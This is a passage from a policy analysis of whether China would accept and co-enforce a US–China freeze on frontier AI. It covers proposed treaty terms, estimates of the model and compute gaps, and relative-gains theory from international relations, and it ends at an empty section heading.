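# Would China Help Enforce an AI Freeze? Relative Gains, Shifting Power and Side Payments

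## What a freeze would ask of China, and how far behind it stands

Several research groups have proposed that the United States and China stop developing more capable artificial intelligence and then ensure that no one else continues. The United States leads in AI models and the chips that run them, and China is second. China would therefore have to stop while it is behind and help hold back everyone further behind. Chinese leaders could see such a deal as protection against a dangerous technology, or as a way to make the American lead permanent.

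A freeze is an agreed halt to, or ceiling on, the development of more capable AI models. Co-enforcement means two powers obey a freeze themselves and jointly make third parties obey it. Third parties are all states, companies and groups outside the United States and China that could develop frontier AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one by having it predict text or complete tasks while software adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make better answers more likely. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The usual yardstick for AI chips is the American company Nvidia's H100, which performs up to 989 trillion of these operations a second. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips of this class. Most freeze proposals try to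 control compute, the computing power that such chips supply, because the chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and large data centers are hard to hide.

### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The proposed freeze would last until the danger has passed, potentially for decades.

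The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data for review and get approval before starting. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Leading developers on both sides had already exceeded the 10^24 limit by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would bar its developer from repeating that run.

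A cap on compute would not stop progress by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the cap could achieve what would have taken about eighty times as much compute at the start. Their draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI, and provides for interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

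The draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, each member must move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into declared facilities that foreign inspectors can enter. Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory to its data center. An Executive Council runs the system, and its only members at the start are the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, even to approve surprise inspections, so either country could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which the draft expressly allows.

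Besides requiring this self-restraint, the draft covers how members treat non-members. Members must not sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, apart from authorized exceptions. They must assist, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable measures against a non-member's AI program. The draft encourages spying on non-members but doesn't require it. As a last resort, it permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers, and it commits the other members not to retaliate.

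So at a minimum, China would have to stop its own chip exports to outsiders and stand aside while the United States acts. Nothing in the text obliges China to attack anyone. But its seat on the council would involve it much more. The council reviews every Protective Action. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval before a mid-sized training run starts in any member country. A company in France, if France joined, would need a Chinese signature. This would burden China but also give it a kind of power it does not have today.

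Scher and colleagues treat the two duties as inseparable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not restrict other countries, the next contender would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. In a later post, MIRI argues that not every country needs to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect holdouts.

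Leaving would be difficult. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, before it goes, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them permanently. Even after leaving, it could face Protective Actions. Finke, who assumes a much looser treaty among the NATO countries and China, recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center took to finish. He reasons that members need time to respond if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. A trailing power that feared being stuck in second place would find Finke's exit terms far easier to accept, and one that feared American cheating would probably like them for the same reason. But those terms would also let either side abandon the freeze with only four months' notice.

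### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI race ends in disaster. On July 9, 2026, it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for avoiding that race (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The proposal describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but don't pause until 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and they restart in 2040 (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). Between the agreement and the pause, both countries keep developing AI under a shared ceiling on capability, which they raise at the same time and rate. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how each side would check the other. The two governments would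 take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them into data centers that both can audit. The project's forecasters expect this to account for 98.5% of chips, and they calculate that a secret program running on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive.

The duties toward third parties are lighter than in the MIRI draft. Washington and Beijing would jointly enforce the deal through the supply chain by telling chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers with less than a real vote, and considers even this a courtesy, since no other country can do much in AI alone. MIRI, however, estimates that the next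 contender would arrive in a couple of years. If MIRI is right, China's help in policing other countries is essential to the deal, whereas Astral Codex Ten's view implies that little more policing is needed once the two powers control the chips.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, described the politics of the agreement in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). It would start with two countries and later include every state with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify the results. AI companies would publish their research methods, and one declared aim is to help other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Data centers built after the deal would face destruction if it collapsed, so that a renewed race would not start with far more compute than the old one. The team puts the chance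 of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20%.

For China, the main difference between the two proposals is when the halt comes. The MIRI draft would stop development while the United States is ahead, although Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. Plan A would give China about six years of shared research and a common ceiling before the pause. Under either proposal, what China would be accepting depends on the size of its gap with the United States when the freeze begins.

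### The gap in models

Estimates of that gap run from near parity to most of a year. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The data run to December 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored 144.6. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September, scored 145.3, and OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 146.8. The error margins on these scores overlap (the one for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2), so the seven-month estimate is much less precise than it sounds.

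American government testers reached a similar estimate with their own benchmarks. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. It was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out, but it also lagged behind the American frontier.

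The case for near parity rests largely on the *AI Index*, Stanford University's annual survey of AI. Caixin Global (2026), reporting in April on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described it as largely closed. But a percentage gap in scores is a poor guide to how many months one model trails another. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 was only about 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out the same month, but it had not clearly passed a model from the spring. The entire gain from the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 was about 21% on that scale. Stanford's 2.7% comes from a different scale, but it could also correspond to a lag of several months.

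The choice of tests also affects how far behind China appears. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But when British and American government institutes tested K3 on hacking tasks, it performed significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A state worried about military uses would presumably give the hacking results more weight.

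Some evidence suggests that the lag shrank during 2026. Epoch AI (2026) finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That comparison does not sort models by country, but Chinese developers make some of the strongest open models, including GLM-5.2. CAISI's eight-month estimate from the same spring points the other way, probably partly because it used different tests. Six to eight months is a reasonable working figure, but it has less independent support than the number of people using it suggests. Finke's seven months come from Epoch AI, and Gan's model takes its six-month assumption from the AI Futures Project. CAISI compares publicly released models, so its estimate would not reflect a stronger system that a laboratory keeps for itself.

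### The gap in chips, and the American export rules

The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its largest estimate for a Chinese model of that year is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Qwen3-Max, about a thirtieth as much. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came out four months after Grok 4. It used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and came within about two and a half points of it on the index. Chinese developers have so far made up for scarce chips by using them efficiently and by building on methods others had already found.

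Shares of the world's total are harder to estimate, because companies seldom disclose what they own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined about 500 large AI computing clusters and found that 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose theirs. Chinese chip production was small at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. xAI's largest data center alone held about that many Nvidia chips. These figures are well over a year old and indicate only the rough scale.

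The production chain explains much of the difference. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. China has its own chain, in which Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures some notable AI chips.

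American policy has aimed to keep China behind. Washington began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019, added AI chips in 2022, and tightened the rules in each of the next three years before partly relaxing them. As of December 2026, the most advanced chip China may buy is Nvidia's H200, and only under license. The H200 computes at the same speed as the H100 and has more memory; the faster Blackwell generation that followed remains off limits. In November 2026 the United States also limited remote access to chips abroad, through which Chinese companies had rented computing time on hardware they could not import. Until then, counting only the chips in China understated the computing power available to Chinese developers.

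The MIRI draft would loosen these rules more for AI chips than for chipmaking equipment. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, so China could expect to buy hardware that it cannot get now, for use under inspection. Equipment transfers would have no such presumption, and each would need the consent of both council members. China would gain a veto over new machines for American factories, and the United States would keep its veto over new machines for Chinese ones. The best factories and nearly all the best machines are currently on the American side.

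## Relative gains: when a state refuses a deal that benefits it

A freeze on terms like MIRI's could leave China safer than an unrestrained race would, but benefit the United States more, because it would keep the better models and chip factories. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s about whether a state would turn down such a deal. Realists see world politics as a contest for security among states that nobody protects, and they expect many refusals. Liberal institutionalists accept much of this view but think treaties and international organizations can make cooperation worthwhile, so they expect fewer refusals.

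The two camps count a state's benefits differently. An absolute gain is what a state gets from a deal compared with having no deal. A relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its rival.

### The realist argument

Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He began from anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above states. A state under attack has no police to call, and no court can force its partners to keep a treaty. Each state therefore has to provide for its own survival.

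States also can't be sure what their partners will want later. China signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in 1950 and fought Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969. A careful government therefore considers what a partner could do in ten or twenty years as well as what that partner wants now.

A partner's ability to harm a state depends on how strong the two are relative to each other. A deal that makes both states richer can still leave one less secure if the other gains much more and can spend that wealth on weapons. Waltz concluded that insecure states considering a bargain must ask "Who will gain more?" If the benefits split two to one, for example, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other.

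This reasoning holds only if a state can turn the gains into power, a premise realists often leave unstated. A treaty on returning stolen paintings could favor one side ten to one without alarming the other.

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) used Waltz's point to predict that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or limit its commitment if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gain is large. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning they care more about not losing ground than about getting ahead. On this account, China could refuse a freeze because it worried about what a stronger United States might do with its advantage, even if it had no ambition to dominate.

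### Grieco's formula

Grieco also wrote the idea down as an equation. Let V be a state's own gain from a deal, W its rival's gain, and k its sensitivity to gaps, meaning how heavily it counts the rival's larger gain as its own loss. The value of the deal in the state's own eyes, U, is then:

U = V − k(W − V)

If k is zero, the state looks only at its absolute gain. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. When the rival gains less than the state, the term in brackets is negative, which makes the deal more attractive to the state.

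Suppose a freeze is worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China, in arbitrary units, and no deal is worth 0 to each. China's utility from the freeze is 6 − 4k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap of 4. At k = 1 its utility is 2, and China accepts. At k = 1.5 it is indifferent. At k = 2 its utility is −2, and it refuses a deal that would have left it 6 better off. The gap favors the United States, which values the freeze at 18 when k = 2. So the more both governments care about gaps, the more the United States values the deal and the less China does.

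The tipping point is V divided by (W − V), and it changes quickly with the split. If China's gain were 8 and the American gain still 10, China would accept at any k below 4. If China's gain were 4, it would refuse at any k above two-thirds. The example assumes that Washington can't pay Beijing to accept. A payment would raise China's gain and reduce the American one.

Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco's formula lets a state accept some deals that his verbal rule forbids. In Lieshout's example, one state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the first state refuses because its partner gains more. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. In the freeze example, China would refuse under the verbal rule whatever the value of k.

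The formula is the more believable of the two. A government that rejected every agreement that favored someone else slightly more would sign almost nothing, yet governments sign thousands of treaties. But the formula's predictions depend on k, and there is no established way to measure k for a government.

### Powell: when an advantage can become force

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained a state's concern with relative gains by the situation it is in, whereas k in Grieco's formula seems to measure how envious a state is. He built a game between two states that care only about their own absolute gains. They trade in an early round, and whichever gains more has a better chance of winning a later war. If a state would lose little by fighting, its partner has to worry that it will use its extra gains to attack, and cooperation breaks down.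 If even the winner would lose more by fighting than it could hope to gain, neither state attacks, so the gap does no harm and they can cooperate.

There is no world government in either case, so anarchy alone can't explain why states worry about relative gains, and Waltz's first premise explains less than it seemed to. The worry depends on whether one side could later use its advantage to take something from the other.

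A rough calculation applies this to the freeze, using invented numbers and a simplified version of Powell's game. Suppose that for each point by which the United States outgains China, it could later take 3 points from China by force or threats, if conditions allowed. Suppose also that the chance of such conditions is one in two. China's expected loss is then 1.5 points for each point of the gap, so k = 1.5 and China is indifferent to the freeze. If the chance is one in ten, k falls to 0.3, and China values the freeze at 4.8. A Chinese government with no envy could therefore have either value of k, depending on what it thought the United States could do to it with its added power.

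In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to gaps. His main case, in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), was how the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, applied trade rules agreed in the 1970s. He attributed European reluctance over some of the rules to fear of uneven gains, even though the Europeans were American allies and did not expect an invasion. If Grieco read the case correctly, states can worry about losing bargaining power or whole industries as well as about war. A broader version of Powell's idea can account for this, since a state can also use an advantage to apply economic pressure. But on Grieco's reading, making war unlikely would not bring k to zero.

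### Snidal: two states or many

The example so far treats the United States and China as the only two states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) showed that the effect of relative gains depends heavily on this assumption. Between two states, one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss. With more than two, states that make a deal can both gain relative to every state outside it, and a state that refuses may fall behind those that cooperate without it.

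The freeze example can show the effect if there is a third state that gains nothing and China compares its own gain with the average gain of the other two. That average is 5, so China's 6 puts it ahead, and a higher k now makes the freeze more attractive. But China would hardly weigh every country equally. If it gives the United States nine-tenths of the weight and the third state one-tenth, the gap it cares about falls only from 4 to 3, and its tipping point rises modestly from k = 1.5 to k = 2. Because two countries have the top models and most of the world's AI computing power, AI is close to the two-state case in which Snidal found that relative gains do obstruct cooperation.

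Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had attacked. Even if Snidal is right, the result is only limited reassurance about an AI freeze, because the relevant number is how many states China regards as serious rivals in AI.

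Snidal's two-state analysis also shows how concern for gaps can threaten an equal deal. Suppose a freeze that both sides keep is worth 4 to each, and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one side cheats, it gets 3, less than it would get by keeping the freeze, and the honest side gets 0. Under Grieco's formula with k = 1, the cheater's 3 becomes 6, because its lead of 3 over its rival is added, while the kept freeze is still worth 4. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer the freeze to the race.

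In this example, any k above one-third creates the dilemma. The threshold is higher when both states gain more from a freeze. If the freeze were worth 10 to each side, k would have to exceed 2.3. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation isn't already a prisoner's dilemma.

### Keohane's objection and Grieco's reply

Grieco was writing against Robert Keohane, the leading liberal institutionalist, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) accepted the realist assumption that states are selfish but argued that realists' conclusions were too pessimistic. Keohane thought states often pass up useful deals because they fear cheating. International institutions can reduce that fear by monitoring compliance, bringing the same governments together repeatedly, and making a reputation for breaking promises more damaging. A state has more reason to keep its word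 if it expects to deal with its partner for decades.

Grieco replied that institutionalists had overlooked half the problem. A state can trust its partner to keep every promise and still refuse a deal, because the partner may gain more from it even when both comply. Inspectors in American data centers could reassure China that the United States had stopped AI development, but the United States would still be ahead. Proposals such as MIRI's focus mostly on verification, which addresses the fear of cheating but does little to address the fear of a freeze that is honest but unequal.

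Keohane and Martin (1995) returned to the question in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to John Mearsheimer, another prominent realist. They concluded from the debate that how much relative gains matter depends on conditions such as the number of major powers and whether military technology favors attack or defense. In their reading, Snidal showed that relative gains matter little when the absolute gains are substantial or when more than two states take part. They also argued that institutions can help with unequal gains as well as with cheating. Members of an alliance, for instance, can disclose their military spending and capacities, so that each sees how the benefits are being shared and can ask for an adjustment.

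That is a fair answer, but the same information could also confirm China's fears. A public register of American data centers would show Beijing exactly how large the gap was. Keohane and Martin make another point that seems more useful. Governments usually have several possible deals to choose from, all better than no deal, that differ in who gains most. An institution can make one of them the obvious choice. A shared ceiling on capability, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, is a natural candidate because it gives both countries the same limit.

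Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, doubts that the argument was well framed. He points out that when two states divide something, whatever one gets the other does not. In his example, India and China reach a settlement that lets China keep what it already holds. The settlement may create goodwill, but India still gets less than it wanted.

A freeze has two effects. It reduces a danger to both countries, which lets each gain without taking from the other. It also determines their relative positions in AI, where any improvement for one is a loss for the other. Whether China treats the deal as cooperation or as a contest probably depends on which effect its leaders think is larger.

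### What experiments have found

Realists and institutionalists both made assumptions about what decision-makers want, and several researchers have tested these on ordinary people. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, compared the rules people follow when their choices affect both themselves and someone else. Some tried to beat the other side, some maximized their own payoff, and others aimed for the largest joint total or an equal split. The weight people gave to relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent and the context. Many tried to come out ahead when both sides stood to gain but considered only their own result when they faced losses. If governments behaved the same way, one that saw a freeze as an escape from disaster would have a lower k than one that saw it as a way to divide up an opportunity.

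Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Different respondents read about trade policies with different gains and losses for Americans and for people in the partner country. Respondents cared more about Americans than about foreigners and chose policies that helped their own side over policies with a larger total benefit. That could be ordinary self-interest, but some respondents, especially those who saw trade as a competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner over one that helped both. They were willing to reject a gain because the partner shared it, as the realist argument predicts.

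Other experiments make the effect look less general. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek surveyed people during the trade war between the United States and China. Respondents wanted their own country to gain more than its partner when both gained from a policy, but the size of their country's advantage mattered little when the partner lost. Political Science Now describes an experiment by Mutz and Lee in which Americans were about equally supportive of a policy that created jobs at home whether the partner country gained or lost jobs. Canadians preferred the version in which both countries gained.

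*Fair Play?* (Brutger and Rathbun 2020) contains the result most relevant to a trailing power. Americans in the study thought equal concessions and benefits were the fairest outcome and liked it best. They reacted especially badly when the United States came out worse than its partner, but felt no comparable injustice when it came out ahead. In Grieco's terms, k was high when the gap went against them and close to zero when it favored them. If that pattern holds elsewhere, American negotiators could sincerely regard a freeze as fair and be surprised by how strongly China objected.

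Nguyen reported parallel survey experiments in China and the United States whose results supported the expectation that citizens of a rising power favor economic cooperation with its rival more than citizens of a declining power do. Schweinberger (2022), in a draft on such experiments, linked American tensions with China to citizens' growing worry about unequal gains. China may be more sensitive to relative gains in a freeze than these results suggest, because trade had allowed it to keep rising, whereas a freeze would stop its rise in AI.

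These experiments don't come close to measuring k for the Chinese leadership. Most of the respondents were American, and Americans and Canadians answered differently, so the results may not hold in other countries. The questions were mostly about jobs and trade, and respondents faced no consequences for a wrong answer. A small group of Communist Party leaders, with military and intelligence advisers, would decide on a freeze, and they would be thinking about the survival of their state and their own rule. They could be far more sensitive to gaps than survey respondents, or less sensitive if their advisers told them that a given gap had no military value. The experiments do show that people care about relative gains, and that how much they care depends on the opponent and the stakes.

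### What would set k for AI

According to Grieco, a state should be more sensitive to gaps in gains when its partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security, and when its own power has been declining rather than rising. Sensitivity should also grow when the state can easily convert the gains into capabilities, and when it can use those capabilities in other areas. China and the United States are rivals, and both treat AI as a security matter. AI can also be used in many areas, since the same model can write software, analyze satellite images and help plan a military operation. The only condition that clearly suggests lower sensitivity for China is that its power has been growing for decades.

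Lieshout adds that states care less about which one gains more when they differ greatly in overall strength. A small country has little chance of changing its rank relative to a much stronger one, so it loses little by letting the stronger country gain more. China, with the world's second-largest economy, has much more to lose from being fixed in second place.

Convertibility varies widely across uses of AI. Hacking is the clearest case of an advantage that a state could use at once, and British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. Faster economic growth would also add to military strength, but over years, and only if companies and ministries learned to use the models well. A lead in models that tutor children or draft contracts would matter militarily mainly as a sign of what else the other side could build. China's k should therefore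 depend on how much of the American lead is in uses with direct military value.

Grieco's formula can't make this distinction, because it counts every kind of gain in the same unit. Suppose the freeze is worth 10 to the United States only because Americans are more frightened of AI than the Chinese are. The gap of 4 then consists of American relief, which the United States can't use against China, so on Powell's reasoning China should ignore it. Suppose instead that each country gains 6 in safety and the United States gets another 4 from keeping its lead. The totals are the same, but the whole gap is now power that the United States could use against China, so China would have reason to care about it.

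Nuclear weapons limit how much harm even a large gap in AI could do. China has several hundred warheads, including some on mobile launchers and submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. Strategists call a nuclear force that can survive an attack and still retaliate a secure second-strike force. Keohane and Martin note that even Mearsheimer accepted that relative gains may not be states' main concern when such forces make aggressive war unlikely. By Powell's reasoning, too, better AI alone should not tempt the United States to attack, because a nuclear war would do it so much damage.

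But deterrence protects a state's survival better than its other interests. Waltz argued in 2000 that nuclear weapons had changed how some states provide for their security but had not changed the anarchic international system. With superior AI, the United States could still do better at cyberattacks, espionage, economic pressure or a limited conflict over Taiwan without making it sensible for China to retaliate with nuclear weapons. China's k would be lower than in a world without nuclear weapons, but not zero.

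AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by helping the United States find hidden launchers and submarines or intercept the missiles that survived a first attack. A Chinese planner who thought existing models could do this would have good reason to reject any freeze that preserved the American lead. If the planner thought only much more capable models could do it, there would be reason to want a freeze, because it would stop either side from building them. The effect of nuclear concerns on China's position therefore depends on technical judgments that outsiders can't easily check.

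A shared risk of catastrophe raises V and W, and need not change k. Suppose stopping AI development is worth an extra 6 to each country because it removes a danger of losing control of the technology. The freeze is now worth 16 to the United States and 12 to China. The gap is still 4, but China's tipping point has doubled to k = 3. At k = 2, where China refused the original deal, it now values the freeze at 4 and accepts. But China's leaders have to believe in the danger. If only Washington believes in it, only the American gain goes up, and Beijing may well suspect that the warnings are a pretext.

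Lieshout's main objection to Grieco is that Grieco looked at who gains more from a deal and neglected how bad things would be without one. Lieshout gives the example of a state that resents how much its ally will gain from an alliance but joins anyway, because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. He also points to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other. Each would hate to be the only one to swerve, but would still prefer that to a crash.

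The freeze example assumed that having no deal was worth 0 to each country, as if a continued race would leave both where they are. Suppose instead that a race would leave the United States 2 better off and China 3 worse off. At k = 2, China would value the race at −3 − 2 × 5, or −13. China would still dislike the original freeze, which it values at −2, but would much prefer it to the race. If China instead expected to catch up, racing could be worth more to it than any freeze that kept it in second place.

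## Whether a freeze would preserve the American lead

If China's leaders expect to catch up with the United States, a freeze would make their present disadvantage permanent, but if they expect to fall further behind, it would help them by keeping the gap from widening. The effect also depends on the terms, because a freeze can halt each country where it stands or let the trailing one rise to a common limit.

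### The comparison with no deal

CAISI estimates that China is eight months behind the United States. If a freeze holds the gap there when it would otherwise have shrunk to four months, China ends up four months further behind than it would have been. If the gap would otherwise have grown to eighteen months, the freeze leaves China ten months closer. The eighteen-month figure comes from McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which estimates that tighter export controls could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months.

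Chinese planners can't know whether the gap would shrink or grow without a deal. Let p be the chance they assign to it shrinking to four months, and 1 − p the chance they assign to it growing to eighteen. The lag they should expect without a deal is then 4p + 18(1 − p), or 18 − 14p, which equals eight months when p is about 71%. If position were all that mattered, China should refuse the freeze only if it thought the chance of halving the gap was above that threshold. If the gap would grow to only twelve months in the bad case, the threshold drops to 50%.

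Months are also an imperfect measure of the lead, because the capability gap that a given lag represents depends on how fast frontier AI improves. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a lag of eight months is about 9 points, and a lag of eighteen months is 21 points, or roughly four-fifths of the improvement from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A freeze would prevent faster progress from widening the gap. Without one, if progress doubled in speed, the eight-month gap would double to about 19 points even if China stayed exactly eight months behind.

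Whether a freeze would help China also depends on how long it lasts. Without a freeze, China might fall further behind by 2028 but catch up by 2040. In that case, a two-year halt would help China, but the decades-long halt that MIRI envisions would keep it from catching up.

### Whether the gap is closing

Several estimates from 2026 suggest that leading Chinese models trail American ones by about three to seven months. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model performed about as well as an American one released six months earlier, and on hacking tasks it matched one released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested through most of 2025. DeepSeek's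 own paper on V4 put its lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Epoch AI's data are less encouraging for China. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a slightly longer lag than the three months found by the same comparison in October 2025, though four months is still shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models. It also puts the average gap at 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the usual speed. The four-month and seven-month estimates of the open-model lag can both be right. As scaling01 explains, models come out in steps, so the estimate depends on whether one matches the trailing model to the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line.

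A large step at the frontier can also undo months of catching up. UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, provides early evidence. AISI and CAISI asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2, a month older, had reached step 11, so Chinese developers were improving quickly but were still well short of the new frontier.

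Press estimates moved even more. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China was two to three months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China could lag by up to nine months, and pointed to export controls and an American crackdown on copying. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). A planner could not safely project the gap two years ahead from these estimates.

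The evidence on chips points more clearly toward a widening gap. Before the 2026 summit in Beijing, McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power that year as American companies. Egypt Independent quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, as saying that developers can't get enough chips from domestic makers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, from UDLAP's Observatorio Global. Chinese companies also have less money to invest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate that American companies together spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 alone.

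Yet Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* observes that four years of chip controls have not produced a large gap in released models. One disputed explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical essay from China's Fudan University, describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. A company that relies on distillation needs access to its rivals' best models. If American companies cut off that access, the Chinese lag could grow without any change in chips.

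AI could widen the gap further by speeding up AI research. A laboratory with better models and more chips can automate more of its research, which helps it build even better models. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that this may already be happening in the United States. Epoch AI's index gives little support for this so far, since a strong feedback loop should make the index rise faster over time, and it has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. But the index would not show an acceleration inside a laboratory that had not yet released the results.

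Over the next year or two, the gap seems more likely to stay near its present size or widen than to halve, mainly because China is short of compute. China's prospects look better over ten or twenty years. JPMorganChase judges that the United States still leads overall but that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse, and it counts energy supply and engineering talent among China's strengths. A Chinese planner who agreed with these assessments could conclude that a short freeze would be useful but that a long one would be dangerous.

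### What each government believes

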